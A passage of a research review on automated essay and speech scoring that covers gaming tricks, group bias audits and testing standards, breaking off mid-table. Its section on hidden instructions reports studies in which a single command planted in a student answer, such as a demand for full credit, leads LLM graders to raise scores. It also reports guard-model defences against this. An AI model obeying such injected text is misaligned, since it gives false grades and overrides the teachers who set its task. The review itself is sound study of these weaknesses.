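The detector can learn rules of this kind. It consists of many decision trees that vote on whether an essay came from BABEL, using the same features as e-rater. It classified all 41,260 test essays correctly. Cahill and colleagues then ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 90, according to their table. The abstract gives 76, which is the figure for only one of the five tasks. Of the 90 flagged essays, human raters had judged 58 unscorable and given 31 a score of 1. ETS received a patent on the method in December 2023.

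In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) calls the detector a solution to a problem that doesn't exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. Students can still memorise rare words and pad their sentences, and Perelman predicts, but does not show, that the detector will miss essays written that way. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 ETS study that replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. E-rater's score stayed the same for 80 to 90 per cent of the essays. Perelman's reply that 5 per cent is only about ten words in a 200-word essay is fair, but the result does suggest that a short list of impressive words won't gain a student much.

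Perelman is right about the larger point, because the detector stops BABEL essays from getting a real score but leaves the scoring of other essays unchanged. Any praise in e-rater's feedback for the organisation of an ordinary essay is no more faithful to the reasons for its score than it was before the detector.

### Scrambled essays and trivial edits

Neural scorers don't have a published list of features to exploit, so researchers have tested them by altering essays. In *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) took 2,600 responses by school students, added song lyrics, false statements or repeated sentences to some, and shuffled or deleted sentences in others. They asked 200 people to score examples. About 92 per cent lowered the score after song lyrics were added, and 69 per cent did so after sentences were shuffled.

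The five scorers varied widely. EASE, an open-source engine with named features, raised the scores of roughly 80 per cent of the altered responses, often by small amounts. One neural network raised about half of the scores when the researchers added text, and another raised only 8.6 per cent, so not all neural scorers ignore irrelevant text.

Kabra and colleagues also tried BABEL essays. They write that almost all the scorers gave these at least 60 per cent of the available range, but in their table only three of the five averaged that much. A scorer built on BERT gave the highest scores, at 87 to 97 per cent depending on the question. It included separate scores for coherence and for relevance to the question. If it had explained its overall scores by reporting those two, learners would have had good reason to believe the explanation, even though the components named for coherence and relevance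 didn't measure them well enough to stop nonsense from scoring highly.

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, looked for the words behind the scores. They used a method called integrated gradients, which gradually turns an empty essay *b* into the real essay *x* and adds up how much each part moves the score:

$$a_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

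Here *F* is the scorer and *a* is the credit for part *i*. The credits add up to the difference between the two scores, so they can be shown as a heat map over the essay.

Shuffling the sentences changed the scores of three neural scorers by 10, 2 and 3 per cent, and about half of the changed scores went up. The credits hardly changed. In the BERT-based scorer, much of the credit went to markers that the software adds to the text. When the researchers deleted a quarter of the words, starting with those that had the least credit, this scorer kept at least 95 per cent of its original agreement with human raters. A comment such as "your ideas follow a logical order" would therefore have had little to do with these scores.

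With the same scorers, adding three unrelated words to an essay raised between 41 and 100 per cent of the scores, depending on the scorer and the question. A program with access to the scorer chose the words. In one case, every essay's score rose, by an average of half the scale. Two experienced raters thought that such additions should lower scores slightly. A student couldn't find the words by guessing, but Singla and colleagues found that they often raised scores on other questions too, so a leaked phrase could help many candidates.

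These scorers wrote no comments, but the trick was visible in the heat maps, where the added words received about three times as much credit as ordinary words. Singla and colleagues trained a detector on these patterns, and it correctly classified 94.3 per cent of the essays in a test set where half contained the trick.

In a real exam, such a detector could raise far too many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 essays contained the trick and the detector made errors equally often on essays with and without it, it would catch about 94 of the 100 but also flag about 5,700 essays without it. About 98 per cent of its warnings would then be wrong. ETS's detector flags few real essays, which is more reassuring, but it looks for a much cruder kind of cheating.

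### Memorised templates

Candidates can't use BABEL in the exam room, but they can memorise an answer beforehand. Perelman cites a 1983 account of readers at Brooklyn College who noticed a batch of placement essays using "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. ETS researchers suspected that memorised passages explained some of the GRE essays that e-rater scored much higher than people did. According to the GRE compendium, ETS responded with software that checks for close similarities between candidates' essays.

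Templates are a particular problem in speech, because a recited answer can be fluent. A candidate describing a chart might recite general phrases about trends and insert two words from the chart's title. An engine that depends heavily on speaking rate and pauses may give this answer a high score. Feedback of "good fluency" would then be faithful, since fluency did raise the score. But the test is meant to measure how well someone speaks without a script, which the learner can't find out from this feedback.

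In August 2025, Pearson added two speaking tasks to PTE Academic and began having human examiners, as well as its engine, assess the content of answers to several tasks. An examiner can notice when a candidate speaks fluently without saying anything about the chart. However, it is hard to separate memorised answers from original ones, because some candidates start with a memorised opening and then add a lot of their own. A yes-or-no label for templates would put them in the same category as someone who recited everything.

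### Instructions hidden in answers

Language models introduced a new weakness called prompt injection. The grading prompt includes the student's answer, so the model may follow an instruction written in it. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports that one commanding sentence in an essay could override a simple, unprotected grading prompt. A human checking the grades would probably notice the sentence, since it doesn't belong in a school essay.

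Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important** You should give me full credits!*, tested such attacks on five graders, including GPT-5-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. To make the test realistic, they used the same attack text on every question and assumed the student knew neither the rubric nor which model was grading.

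They tried short handwritten instructions, instructions that another language model had improved through trial and error, and long lists of false grading examples. They measured how often the score rose and by how much:

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a_i') > f(a_i)\big], \qquad \text{average gain} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{f(a_i') - f(a_i)}{R_i}$$

Here *f* is the grader's score, *a* the original answer, *a′* the answer with the added text, and *R* the score range for that question. The average gain is useful because some scores would rise by chance if the model graded the same answer twice. Li and colleagues conclude that the graders remain highly vulnerable and that even simple attacks can work despite defences.

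When an attack succeeded, the model's explanation often correctly identified what had changed the score, which was unexpected. It contained a phrase such as "following your updated instruction, I assign a higher score", which no teacher would accept as a reason for a grade. The rationales for BABEL essays, by contrast, sounded reasonable but were false.

Li and colleagues used these accurate rationales as a defence. One guard model checks each answer before grading, and a second checks the grader's rationale for signs that the grader followed an instruction. The second check works only if the rationales continue to show these signs. A developer who trains the grader to write more convincing feedback, without rewarding faithfulness, might remove them. Many grading systems also show only a score, so neither the student nor the teacher would see them.

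Other tricks need separate tests, because a scorer that resists one trick may not resist another. In an experiment mentioned earlier, a language-model scorer did not reward meaningless padding, but other models changed their scores in response to irrelevant remarks about how reviewers had received an answer. An older trick is to reuse words from the question. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 study of three engines for scoring short answers, in which Higgins and Heilman found that this could raise the score. How much such tricks helped varied greatly between engines, and Higgins and Heilman found that nobody could predict this from an engine's design alone.

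### The dilemma of disclosure

An honest account of how an engine scores can help people game it. The BABEL team designed their program largely from Attali and Burstein's published description of e-rater. But outsiders also needed that description to compare e-rater's feedback with its weights. If the operator gives only a vague account, learners don't find out what to improve.

The problem depends on what candidates would do with the information:

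| What the operator tells candidates | Easiest way to act on it | Likely effect on the writing |
|---|---|---|
| "Longer discourse units raise the development score." | Repeat each point in more words | Worse |
| "Rare words raise the vocabulary score." | Memorise a list | Often worse |
| "Verb errors lower the score." | Correct the verbs | Better |
| "The score reflects features of good writing." | None | None |

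The first two statements would be faithful for an engine like e-rater, but they are dangerous to disclose because the features are only stand-ins for good writing. The third is safe to disclose because the easiest way to improve the feature is also a way to write better. The last contains nothing that cheats or learners could use.

Perelman argues that ETS's public account of the GRE was of this last kind. In 2020, ETS described e-rater on its website only in general terms and told candidates that the scoring emphasised critical thinking over grammar. Perelman worries that test-preparation companies know what the engine rewards, so candidates who can afford coaching learn it while others believe the official description. On this argument, secrecy can disadvantage candidates without coaching even if it prevents some gaming, though Perelman gives no figures for how much such coaching raises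 scores.

Secrecy may not prevent much gaming either. BABEL also got high scores from three other engines, including a classroom version of the commercial engine IntelliMetric. BABEL's creators built it in only four weekly meetings.

Operators could reasonably keep some details secret, such as the exact threshold at which a detector flags repetition, since no honest writer would use that number to improve an essay. But if publishing the features that determine ordinary scores would ruin the test, the test is rewarding something other than the skill it is supposed to measure.

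### Human second scoring and better features

Having a person score the same essay limits what a candidate can gain from fooling the engine. In one arrangement, the engine only checks the human score. If the two differ, a second person scores the essay, and the machine's score never counts. ETS's GRE compendium describes a 2004 study by Brent Bridgeman of 5,950 people who had taken the writing test twice. It compared several ways of scoring one attempt by how well they predicted the human score on the other:

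| Scoring of each essay | Within half a point of the other attempt |
|---|---|
| **One person** | 72.9% |
| **One person, checked by e-rater** | 75.5% |
| **Two people** | 76.6% |
| **One person and e-rater combined** | 77.7% |

The check recovered about 70 per cent of the benefit of a second human rater. The study didn't test gaming, so it doesn't show how many tricks the check would catch. But when only human scores count, a candidate gains nothing by fooling e-rater unless the same trick also fools a person.

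The combined score was slightly more accurate, but it again gave the engine's score some effect on the result. By 2020, according to the ETS page that Perelman quotes, the GRE averaged the human and e-rater scores if they closely agreed, and otherwise brought in a second person. A trick that raised the machine score a lot would therefore lead to another human reading, but the gain from one that raised it only a little might be included in the average.

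Human scoring also changes what counts as a faithful rationale. If the reported score is the rater's alone, the engine's comments can't be the reasons for it, even if they describe the essay accurately. In New Zealand, people check the scripts that the engine flags, and the same problem arises whenever they change a score.

Developers can also try to measure the construct more directly. The 2016 version of e-rater had new features for grammaticality, coherence and the use of source material. Cahill and colleagues found that it gave lower scores to many BABEL essays on three of the five tasks. The scores barely changed on the fourth task and didn't change on the fifth, which asked candidates to summarise and compare two sources.

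They also tested a measure of whether an essay's words belong together. It represents each word as a vector and averages the similarity between all pairs of content words. On an opinion task for learners of English, real essays averaged 0.132 and BABEL essays 0.093, with almost no overlap. On the summary task, the averages were 0.103 and 0.093, and many real essays scored no higher than the nonsense ones, so using the measure as a strict filter there would penalise honest candidates.

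Another approach is to train a scorer on altered essays with suitably reduced scores. When Kabra and colleagues tried this, it helped only marginally.

A better coherence feature could ease the dilemma of disclosure, because candidates would have to write more coherently to raise its value. But developers need to show that it works this way. They could shuffle the sentences of good essays and check that both the feature's value and the final score fall. They could then ask students to raise the value by any means they like and have human raters judge the resulting essays.

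## Checking scores and reasons for differences between groups

Suppose a Korean speaker's essay gets a 3, with the comment "narrow range of sentence patterns". The comment passes every counterfactual test, because varying the sentences raises the score and no other change does. An equally good essay by a German speaker might still get a 3.5, perhaps because the scorer rewards phrasing that comes easily to German speakers. The comment on the Korean speaker's essay is faithful, but it doesn't show how the scorer treats anyone else. A group effect is a difference between averages, so finding one requires scores from many people.

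### Standardised mean differences

The usual first check compares machine and human scores for the same responses, one group at a time. Dividing the difference between the two averages by a standard deviation gives the standardised mean difference (SMD):

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar M - \bar H}{\sqrt{(s_M^2 + s_H^2)/2}}$$

Here *M̄* and *H̄* are the group's average machine and human scores, and *s* is the standard deviation of each. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, ETS's compendium of GRE research, include figures for essays from 2009 and 2010. On the task of discussing an issue, test takers in China averaged 2.96 from human raters, with a standard deviation of 0.58, and 3.41 from e-rater, with a standard deviation of 0.76. Their SMD is

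$$\frac{3.41 - 2.96}{\sqrt{(0.76^2 + 0.58^2)/2}} \approx 0.67$$

or 0.68 from the unrounded scores. ETS's guidelines called for a closer look at any group above 0.10.

Researchers don't all divide by the same standard deviation. Human scores in China were unusually close together, which makes this gap look larger. If the standard deviation for all test takers were 0.9, the gap would be 0.50 standard deviations.

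A small SMD is reassuring only if the group is large enough. When human and machine scores have similar spreads and correlate at *r*, the standard error of the SMD for *n* essays is about √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*). With a correlation of 0.75 and 50 essays, the standard error is 0.10, so a gap at ETS's threshold would be hard to tell from no gap. Using 200 essays would halve it to 0.05.

### Which groups e-rater scored differently

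For most groups in the GRE data, e-rater's average was close to the human one:

| Group | Essays | SMD (e-rater minus human) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tested in China** | 4,005 | 0.68 |
| **Tested in India** | 7,887 | 0.09 |
| **Tested in Korea** | 1,008 | 0.02 |
| **Tested in Japan** | 303 | −0.02 |
| **Tested in Taiwan** | 672 | −0.06 |
| **White** | 56,058 | −0.04 |
| **Hispanic** | 5,401 | −0.05 |
| **African American** | 6,263 | −0.09 |
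| **Asian** | 8,746 | 0.09 |

The differences by gender were also too small to cause concern. New Zealand's review of its writing scorer similarly found subgroup gaps of less than 0.06 points.

The gap for China appeared in more than one sample. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2014), in *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays*, summarise an earlier study in which e-rater's average score for mainland China was also 0.45 points above the human average. Taiwan shares a language with the mainland but showed no such gap, so they doubted that the cause was linguistic. They suggested that coaching schools on the mainland encouraged students to memorise long stretches of generic, correct text. Consistent with this explanation, the gap was smaller on the argument-analysis task, where such text is harder to use.

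Ramineni and Williamson (2018), in *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, looked for causes by combining statistics with human review of the essays. Raters appeared to follow conditional rules, while e-rater added up weighted features. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite the study's finding that e-rater seemed less severe on language than the raters. *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, a post on the TOEFL Resources blog for English teachers, quotes what appears to be the same report on "shell text", the prefabricated framework of a memorised essay. ETS trained raters to treat shell text neutrally, but e-rater had no equivalent training and may have given credit for it. Both differences would raise e-rater's score relative to the raters' for an essay with a polished framework and many errors in the writer's own sentences. These explanations are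 still hypotheses, since nobody removed the shell text and rescored the essays.

Memorised text doesn't explain why e-rater gave African American test takers lower scores than human raters did. On the argument task, their average score was 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater. In an evaluation of more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007, the standardised mean difference (SMD) between e-rater and human scores for this group reached −0.18.

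Because of these gaps, ETS at first used e-rater on the GRE only to check human scores, which kept the gaps out of the reported results. ETS later adopted averaging, which would let part of any remaining gap into the reported results.

### Finding the feature behind a gap

Once a gap appears, the next question is which feature carries it. In a feature-based engine, we can take essays with the same human score from groups A and B and split the difference between their average machine scores into one part per feature:

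$$\text{gap} = b\sum_k w_k\,(\bar z_{k,A} - \bar z_{k,B})$$

As before, *w* is a feature's weight, *z* its standardised value, and *b* converts the result to the reporting scale. Attali found that TOEFL candidates from Asia did better than others on organisation and worse on errors, so an invented engine might produce these figures:

| Feature | Weight | Group A's average minus group B's | Contribution to the gap |
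|---|---|---|---|
| **Organisation and development** | 0.50 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| **Vocabulary** | 0.20 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| **Error rates** | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| **Total** | | | +0.20 |

Writers in group A score higher than equally good writers in group B because of organisation, but the feedback page mostly shows underlined errors. Those comments are faithful, since the errors did lower the scores, but they leave out the larger effect of organisation. An auditor could count how often the comments in each group mention organisation. If they mention it no more often in group A, the rationales omit the feature that causes the gap.

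With an end-to-end scorer, the auditor can instead make the same edit to essays from both groups, such as replacing memorised phrases with plain ones, and see whether the score gap shrinks.

### First language and speech scores

Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, tested a speech engine similar to SpeechRater on 6,768 answers by speakers of six first languages, with equal numbers of speakers of each language. Raters had scored the answers from 1 to 4. The engine's SMD was −0.26 for Japanese speakers and between −0.08 and 0.08 for Arabic, Chinese, German, Korean and Spanish speakers.

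An SMD can cross the 0.10 threshold even when the scorer has no information about first language. Loukina and colleagues demonstrated this by adding random noise to the human scores and using the result to predict them. The predictions still had an SMD of −0.13 for German speakers and 0.11 for Japanese speakers. Noisy predictions lie closer to the overall average than human scores do, so strong groups lose and weak groups gain. If human and machine scores correlate at *r*, a scorer that is blind to group membership should have an SMD of about

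$$(r - 1)\,\bar z_H$$

where *z̄* is the group's average human score, in standard deviations from the overall average. German speakers were about 0.79 above average and the simulated scores correlated with human ones at 0.83, which gives (0.83 − 1) × 0.79 = −0.13. The remedy for this kind of gap is a more accurate scorer. Looking for something odd in how it handles German accents would be a waste of time.

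Loukina and colleagues therefore also compared speakers who had the same human score. This reversed the result for German speakers. The real engine had scored them 0.11 points too low overall relative to Spanish speakers, but it scored them 0.16 points higher than Spanish speakers with the same human score.

The second comparison has a distortion of its own, which they set aside by treating human scores as correct. Some answers that got a 3 from a rater deserved a 4, and these are more common in a group with a high average. An accurate engine would therefore give that group higher scores among the 3s. The expected gap is roughly (1 − ρ) times the difference between the groups' average human scores, where ρ is the reliability of a human score. Two raters correlated at 0.66, and using that for ρ gives:

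| Compared with Spanish speakers | Difference in average human score | Gap expected from luck in human scores | Gap found at equal human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German** | +0.43 | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| **Arabic** | −0.18 | −0.06 | Not significant |
| **Korean** | −0.29 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| **Chinese** | −0.32 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| **Japanese** | −0.63 | −0.21 | −0.33 |

This is only an approximation, but it suggests that chance in the human scores could account for nearly all of these gaps, except part of the one for Japanese speakers. That group also had the only SMD above the threshold, in the opposite direction from what a noisy but blind scorer would produce. Both comparisons therefore point to a real difference in how the engine scored Japanese speakers.

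Loukina and colleagues then looked for the features responsible. Among speakers with equal human scores, first language explained up to 11 per cent of the variation in a feature. A comment based on such a feature would reach speakers of some languages more often than equally good speakers of others. They removed every feature above 3 per cent, which left 34 of 77:

| | All features | 34 features | Separate model for each language |
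|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlation with human scores** | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| **Variation in scoring error explained by first language** | 1.7% | 4.5% | Not significant |
| **The same, at equal human scores** | 6.2% | 3.0% | 13.5% |

No version was the fairest on both measures. Separate models removed the overall gap by using the speaker's first language to set the score, which few people would accept in an international test.

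Loukina and colleagues did not measure how much of the gap for Japanese speakers came from speech recognition errors. Researchers could find out by having people correct the transcripts of a few hundred answers from each group and then scoring the answers again. If the SMD for Japanese speakers shrank from −0.26 to −0.10 and the other groups' SMDs did not change, recognition errors would account for more than half of the gap. Some of the gap could also come from content, which the raters considered but none of the 77 features measured. First language is only a rough stand-in for accent, so a test of the effect of accent would need recordings that listeners had rated for accent strength.

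### When the human scores are biased

All of these comparisons use human scores as the standard. Suppose that raters take half a point off answers with a strong accent, even when every word is clear. An engine trained on those scores may learn to do the same. A speaker who deserves a 3.5 then gets a 3 from both the raters and the engine, and the SMD is zero. A fairer engine would give the 3.5, but its SMD would be positive and ETS's rule would flag it.

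Equal correlations across groups prove even less, since subtracting half a point from every score in one group leaves the correlation within that group unchanged. On the GRE's issue task, e-rater correlated better with a human rater than two human raters did with each other in every gender and ethnic group studied. But it gave African American and American Indian men slightly lower average scores than human raters did.

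ETS also compared e-rater's scores with grades and with results on other parts of the GRE, which come from outside the scoring process. If speakers from one group did better in later courses than others with the same human score, the raters may have been too harsh on them, although grades can be biased as well. A more direct test is to have actors record the same answer in several accents and give each version to different raters. If the scores still differed when listeners understood every word, the difference would be bias in the human scores, unless the rubric penalises accent itself.

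### Group gaps in language-model scores

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B trained on 480 scored essays. It scored 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data contain only a low, medium or high band for each essay, based on human scores. The model chose the right band about equally often for German and Japanese speakers, but its errors went in opposite directions:

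| | All essays in the right band | Medium essays in the right band | High essays in the right band |
|---|---|---|---|
| **German speakers** | 76.5% | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| **Japanese speakers** | 79.1% | 91.9% | 51.6% |

Within each band, speakers of European languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher than speakers of East Asian languages, on a scale from 0 to 5. Gayed ruled out an imbalance in the training essays as the cause. Korean and Spanish speakers had written nearly the same number of training essays, but the model scored Korean speakers 0.34 standard deviations below the average for their band and Spanish speakers 0.11 above it.

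Gayed could not tell whether this was bias or a real difference in quality within the three broad bands. The second explanation is more plausible than it may seem, because across the 11 languages, a group's gap correlates at 0.94 with its share of essays in the high band. A group with many excellent essays probably has better essays within each band too, so an unbiased scorer would produce much the same pattern. To test this, raters who don't know the writers' first languages could score a sample from each band to the nearest half point.

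Gayed also describes a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu of a GPT-3.5 model trained on essays by speakers of four languages. The model gave all four groups higher scores than human raters did, and the difference was largest for German speakers, with a standardized mean difference of 0.29.

ETS tested GPT-4o on 13,121 essays by American students, according to The Hechinger Report. The model's scores averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human raters, and the gap was about a quarter of a point wider for Asian American students. E-rater, by contrast, scored test takers in China much higher than human raters did. The two groups of writers are very different, but the contrast is a good reason to check each new scorer separately.

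Other studies have found little or no gap. Yancey and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to rate short essays by English learners and concluded that bias did not vary significantly by gender or first language. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) cites that result and reports almost no gender gap in GPT-4o's scores for nearly 5,600 American school essays.

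They did find a gap by first language, and asked whether it depended on the model's ability to infer a writer's background. In separate sessions, GPT-4o scored each essay and guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English. It was right about 82 per cent of the time, which is worse than always guessing "native", since 90 per cent of the writers were native speakers. For gender, the model answered "uncertain" for about 92 per cent of the essays.

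Where GPT-4o had guessed the writer's first language correctly, first language explained 9.3 per cent of the variation in scoring error among essays with equal human scores. Where it had not, the effect was not significant. Essays that are easy to recognise as non-native probably contain more unusual phrasing, which could affect both the guess and the score, so this result doesn't show that the model inferred the writer's background and then marked the essay differently. Kwako and Ormerod (2024) studied a smaller network, XLNet, in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*. Yang and colleagues report that XLNet's internal activations also contained information about students' groups, though the scorer may not have used it.

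Changing the phrasing directly gives better evidence. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote answers to 60 questions and then reworded each one in three ways, keeping the content the same. They told two open-weight models to grade content only and to ignore grammar and style. These are the average losses on the 20 essay questions, on a scale from 1 to 10:

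| Version of the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| **Informal language** | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| **Non-native phrasing** | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| **Grammar errors** | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the same changes made little difference, and only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant. The study is small, and slang can make an argument less precise even when the writer means to preserve the content. The models also wrote a short justification for each grade, so researchers can check the stated reasons. If the justification for a non-native version cites a weak argument and the one for the original doesn't, it attributes an effect of the phrasing to the content.

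### Feedback that changes with the described student

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four GPT and Llama models write feedback on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders, and changed only the description of the student between prompts. One prompt contained no information about the student, and the others added a sentence such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino" or "The student is unmotivated to succeed in this class".

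When the prompt described the student as an English language learner, the comments concentrated on spelling, verbs and correct form. Without that description, comments on the same essays more often addressed evidence and argument. Feedback for students described as Hispanic also stressed correct English, while feedback for those described as White focused more on evidence and structure. Students described as Black got more praise and less criticism.

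To measure the size of these shifts, Tan and colleagues found the 20 words most typical of the feedback for each description, then calculated what share of all the words they made up, leaving out common words and words about the essay topic:

| Description added | Share with no description | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmotivated** | 5.8% | 4.3 |
| **English language learner** | 4.9% | 3.8 |
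| **Learning disability** | 3.3% | 3.3 |
| **Hispanic** | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| **Black** | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| **Asian** | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| **Female** | 6.1% | 0.6 |

The increases are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the words from the same feedback in which they then counted them. They also prompted the models for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", which encouraged tailoring. Some tailoring may be good teaching, since an English learner may well want more help with verbs.

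Such comments have a serious problem, though, as reasons for a score. The models in this study gave no scores, but suppose a website attaches their feedback to a score computed from the essay alone. Two students submit the same essay, and one reads that grammar held it back while the other reads that it needed more evidence. The score has the same causes in both cases, so the explanations differ only because of the description. Both comments might name real causes, but at most one can name the main cause.

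If the scorer also receives the description, the score may change. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, describes a study in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical writing samples with different student profiles. The scores varied with cues about race, family income and type of school. A faithful rationale for these scores would have to mention the profile.

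A developer can test for both problems by submitting every essay twice with different descriptions:

| | Rationale stays the same | Rationale changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Score stays the same** | No sign of an effect | The description affects the stated reasons |
| **Score changes** | The rationale omits a cause of the score | Faithful only if it names the description as a cause |

As with any counterfactual test, the developer needs to compare these changes with those that occur when the same essay and description are submitted twice.

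Schools may not realise that their software passes on such descriptions. Phalen told Education Week (2026) that nobody knows what information about students these tools can get from the learning-management systems they connect to. Removing names and profiles from the prompt is an easy precaution. When Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha or Juan, the shifts in feedback were smaller and less consistent than with an explicit description. But the scorer still has to read the essay, which itself contains clues to the writer's background.

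## What testing standards and law require of a score justification

Two students who submit the same essay and get the same score, but are given different reasons for it, have good grounds for complaint. Whether the provider has broken a rule depends on what the score is for and where the students live. Professional standards describe the evidence a test provider should have, but providers can often ignore them without penalty. Legal rules are enforceable, but most concern who made a decision and what people can find out about it. Very few standards or legal rules directly require the reasons given for a score to be the actual reasons for it.

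### The Standards and their legal force

The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes the main professional code, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The current edition dates from 2014, before anyone used large language models to score tests. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement* that the worry about transparency at that time was how a scoring engine defined and combined its features.

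The *Standards* are being revised. AERA announced the revision committee in *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024). At a conference session in 2026, AERA and NCME invited comments on major changes to the chapters on operations, which cover scoring, documentation and the rights of test takers. The numbering and wording below come from the 2014 edition and may change.

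The individual standards use the word "should", and the three organisations can't fine a company for disregarding them. The standards have some indirect legal force in the United States, where federal law requires state school tests to be consistent with nationally recognised testing standards. A website that scores practice essays has no such obligation.

### Claims about how a scorer works

Standard 1.12 covers the processes behind responses and scores. A provider whose case for a test includes claims about how its scorers work should support those claims with theory or data. The same chapter applies this to human judges. A developer who expects judges to use particular criteria should check whether they do, and whether anything irrelevant, such as handwriting, influences them.

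Suppose a company tells schools that its language model judges organisation according to the rubric. Under this standard, the company needs evidence about what the model does. The counterfactual tests described earlier would supply that evidence, but a fluent rationale would not, because it is another output of the model being questioned.

The standard has two weaknesses, though. It accepts theoretical as well as empirical evidence, and it applies only to claims that are part of the provider's case. If the provider calls the model's comments "suggestions for improvement", it makes no claim about how the model arrived at the score, so the standard doesn't apply.

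Researchers also sometimes accept a model's account of its own scoring. Bulut and colleagues had a human rater and two versions of ChatGPT score 30 stories by college students of Chinese on a scale from 0 to 6. For the story they publish, both versions gave 3 for task completion, 2 for delivery, 2 for language use and 2 overall. The human rater gave the story a 3. Bulut and colleagues concluded that the models averaged the three criteria, while the rater gave priority to task completion.

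The numbers fit an average, since (3 + 2 + 2)/3 is 2.33, which rounds to 2. But the evidence for averaging comes from the models' own explanations. To test it, someone could rewrite the story so that only its coverage of the task improved. If the task score rose from 3 to 6, the average would be 3.33, which rounds to 3. A scorer that gave priority to the task would probably give a higher overall score.

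*Establishing Standards of Best Practice in Automated Scoring* (Wood, Yao and colleagues, 2021), a review for the testing company ACT, quotes a proposal by Powers and others to test a scoring engine by having some raters read essays slowly and others quickly. Better agreement with the slow readers would support the validity of the engine's scores. This comparison would be useful, especially if hurried raters concentrate on errors, but an engine could still match the careful readers' scores by a different method.

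### Trait scores and the gaps between them

Standard 1.14 requires a rationale and evidence for any subscore that a provider encourages people to interpret. The official comment adds that separate scores should be reliable and distinct. Haberman's criterion is one way to check this. A provider that combines trait scores into a total should also explain how.

The comment also asks for separate evidence about the differences between scores. This matters because learners use trait scores mainly to find their weakest skill. If two trait scores have the same spread and independent errors, the reliability of the difference between them is

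$$r_{\text{diff}} = \frac{r - c}{1 - c}$$

where *r* is the reliability of each score and *c* is the correlation between them. With a reliability of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.60, the result is 0.15/0.40, or about 0.38. More than 60 per cent of the variation in the gaps between the two traits would then be luck, although each score looks respectable by itself. A provider that tells a learner "structure is your weakest area" needs evidence about that gap.

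An unfaithful trait score, such as e-rater's for development, could still pass the checks for reliability and distinctness. Because the standard requires the provider to support the interpretation, a strict reviewer could rightly object that the provider has no evidence for calling the length of discourse units "development". But a reviewer who looks only at reliabilities and correlations would miss the problem.

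Standard 1.15 extends the requirement to single test items and small groups of items. The official comment recommends that score reports discourage readers from overinterpreting these detailed results when they contain a lot of error. The same caution makes sense for an underlined verb, even though it isn't a test item.

### Scoring algorithms and automatic comments

Under Standard 4.19, the one specifically about automated scoring, the provider should document what responses are like at each score level and give the theoretical and empirical basis for using the algorithm. According to Bulut and colleagues, the standard also calls for research support before an engine is used, such as rates of agreement with human raters and evidence that the algorithm isn't biased against some groups. NCME's *Testing Standards* acknowledges a tension between companies' wish to keep their algorithms private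 and test users' need to evaluate them.

All of this evidence is about the engine in general or about typical responses at a given level, so a provider could meet the standard in full and still give a false reason for a particular score. The false reason can even be the description of the level. This probably happened when ETS's practice site praised nonsense essays for a "well-organized analysis", a phrase that may be accurate for most essays that earn a 6 but was wrong for those.

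Standard 6.11 is the closest to a rule about rationales. When a provider reports automatically generated interpretations of someone's performance, their sources, rationale and empirical basis should be available, and the provider should describe their limitations. A comment such as "Weak organisation lowered your score" makes two claims that need different evidence:

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
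|---|---|
| The essay is poorly organised | Experienced teachers read the essay and agree |
| Poor organisation lowered the score | The score rises when an editor improves the organisation, and rises less after other improvements |

A provider with evidence only for the first claim could argue that its comments have an empirical basis, so a fluent but unfaithful rationale might pass. On a stricter reading, the rationale would fail because it also makes the second claim. The requirement to describe limitations offers a fair solution, since a provider that has never tested whether its comments explain its scores can tell learners so.

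### The Williamson thresholds

The Standards contain no numerical pass marks for a scoring engine. Developers usually take these from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), whose *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* came out of practice at ETS. Wood and colleagues list the main ones:

| What the developer compares | Threshold |
|---|---|
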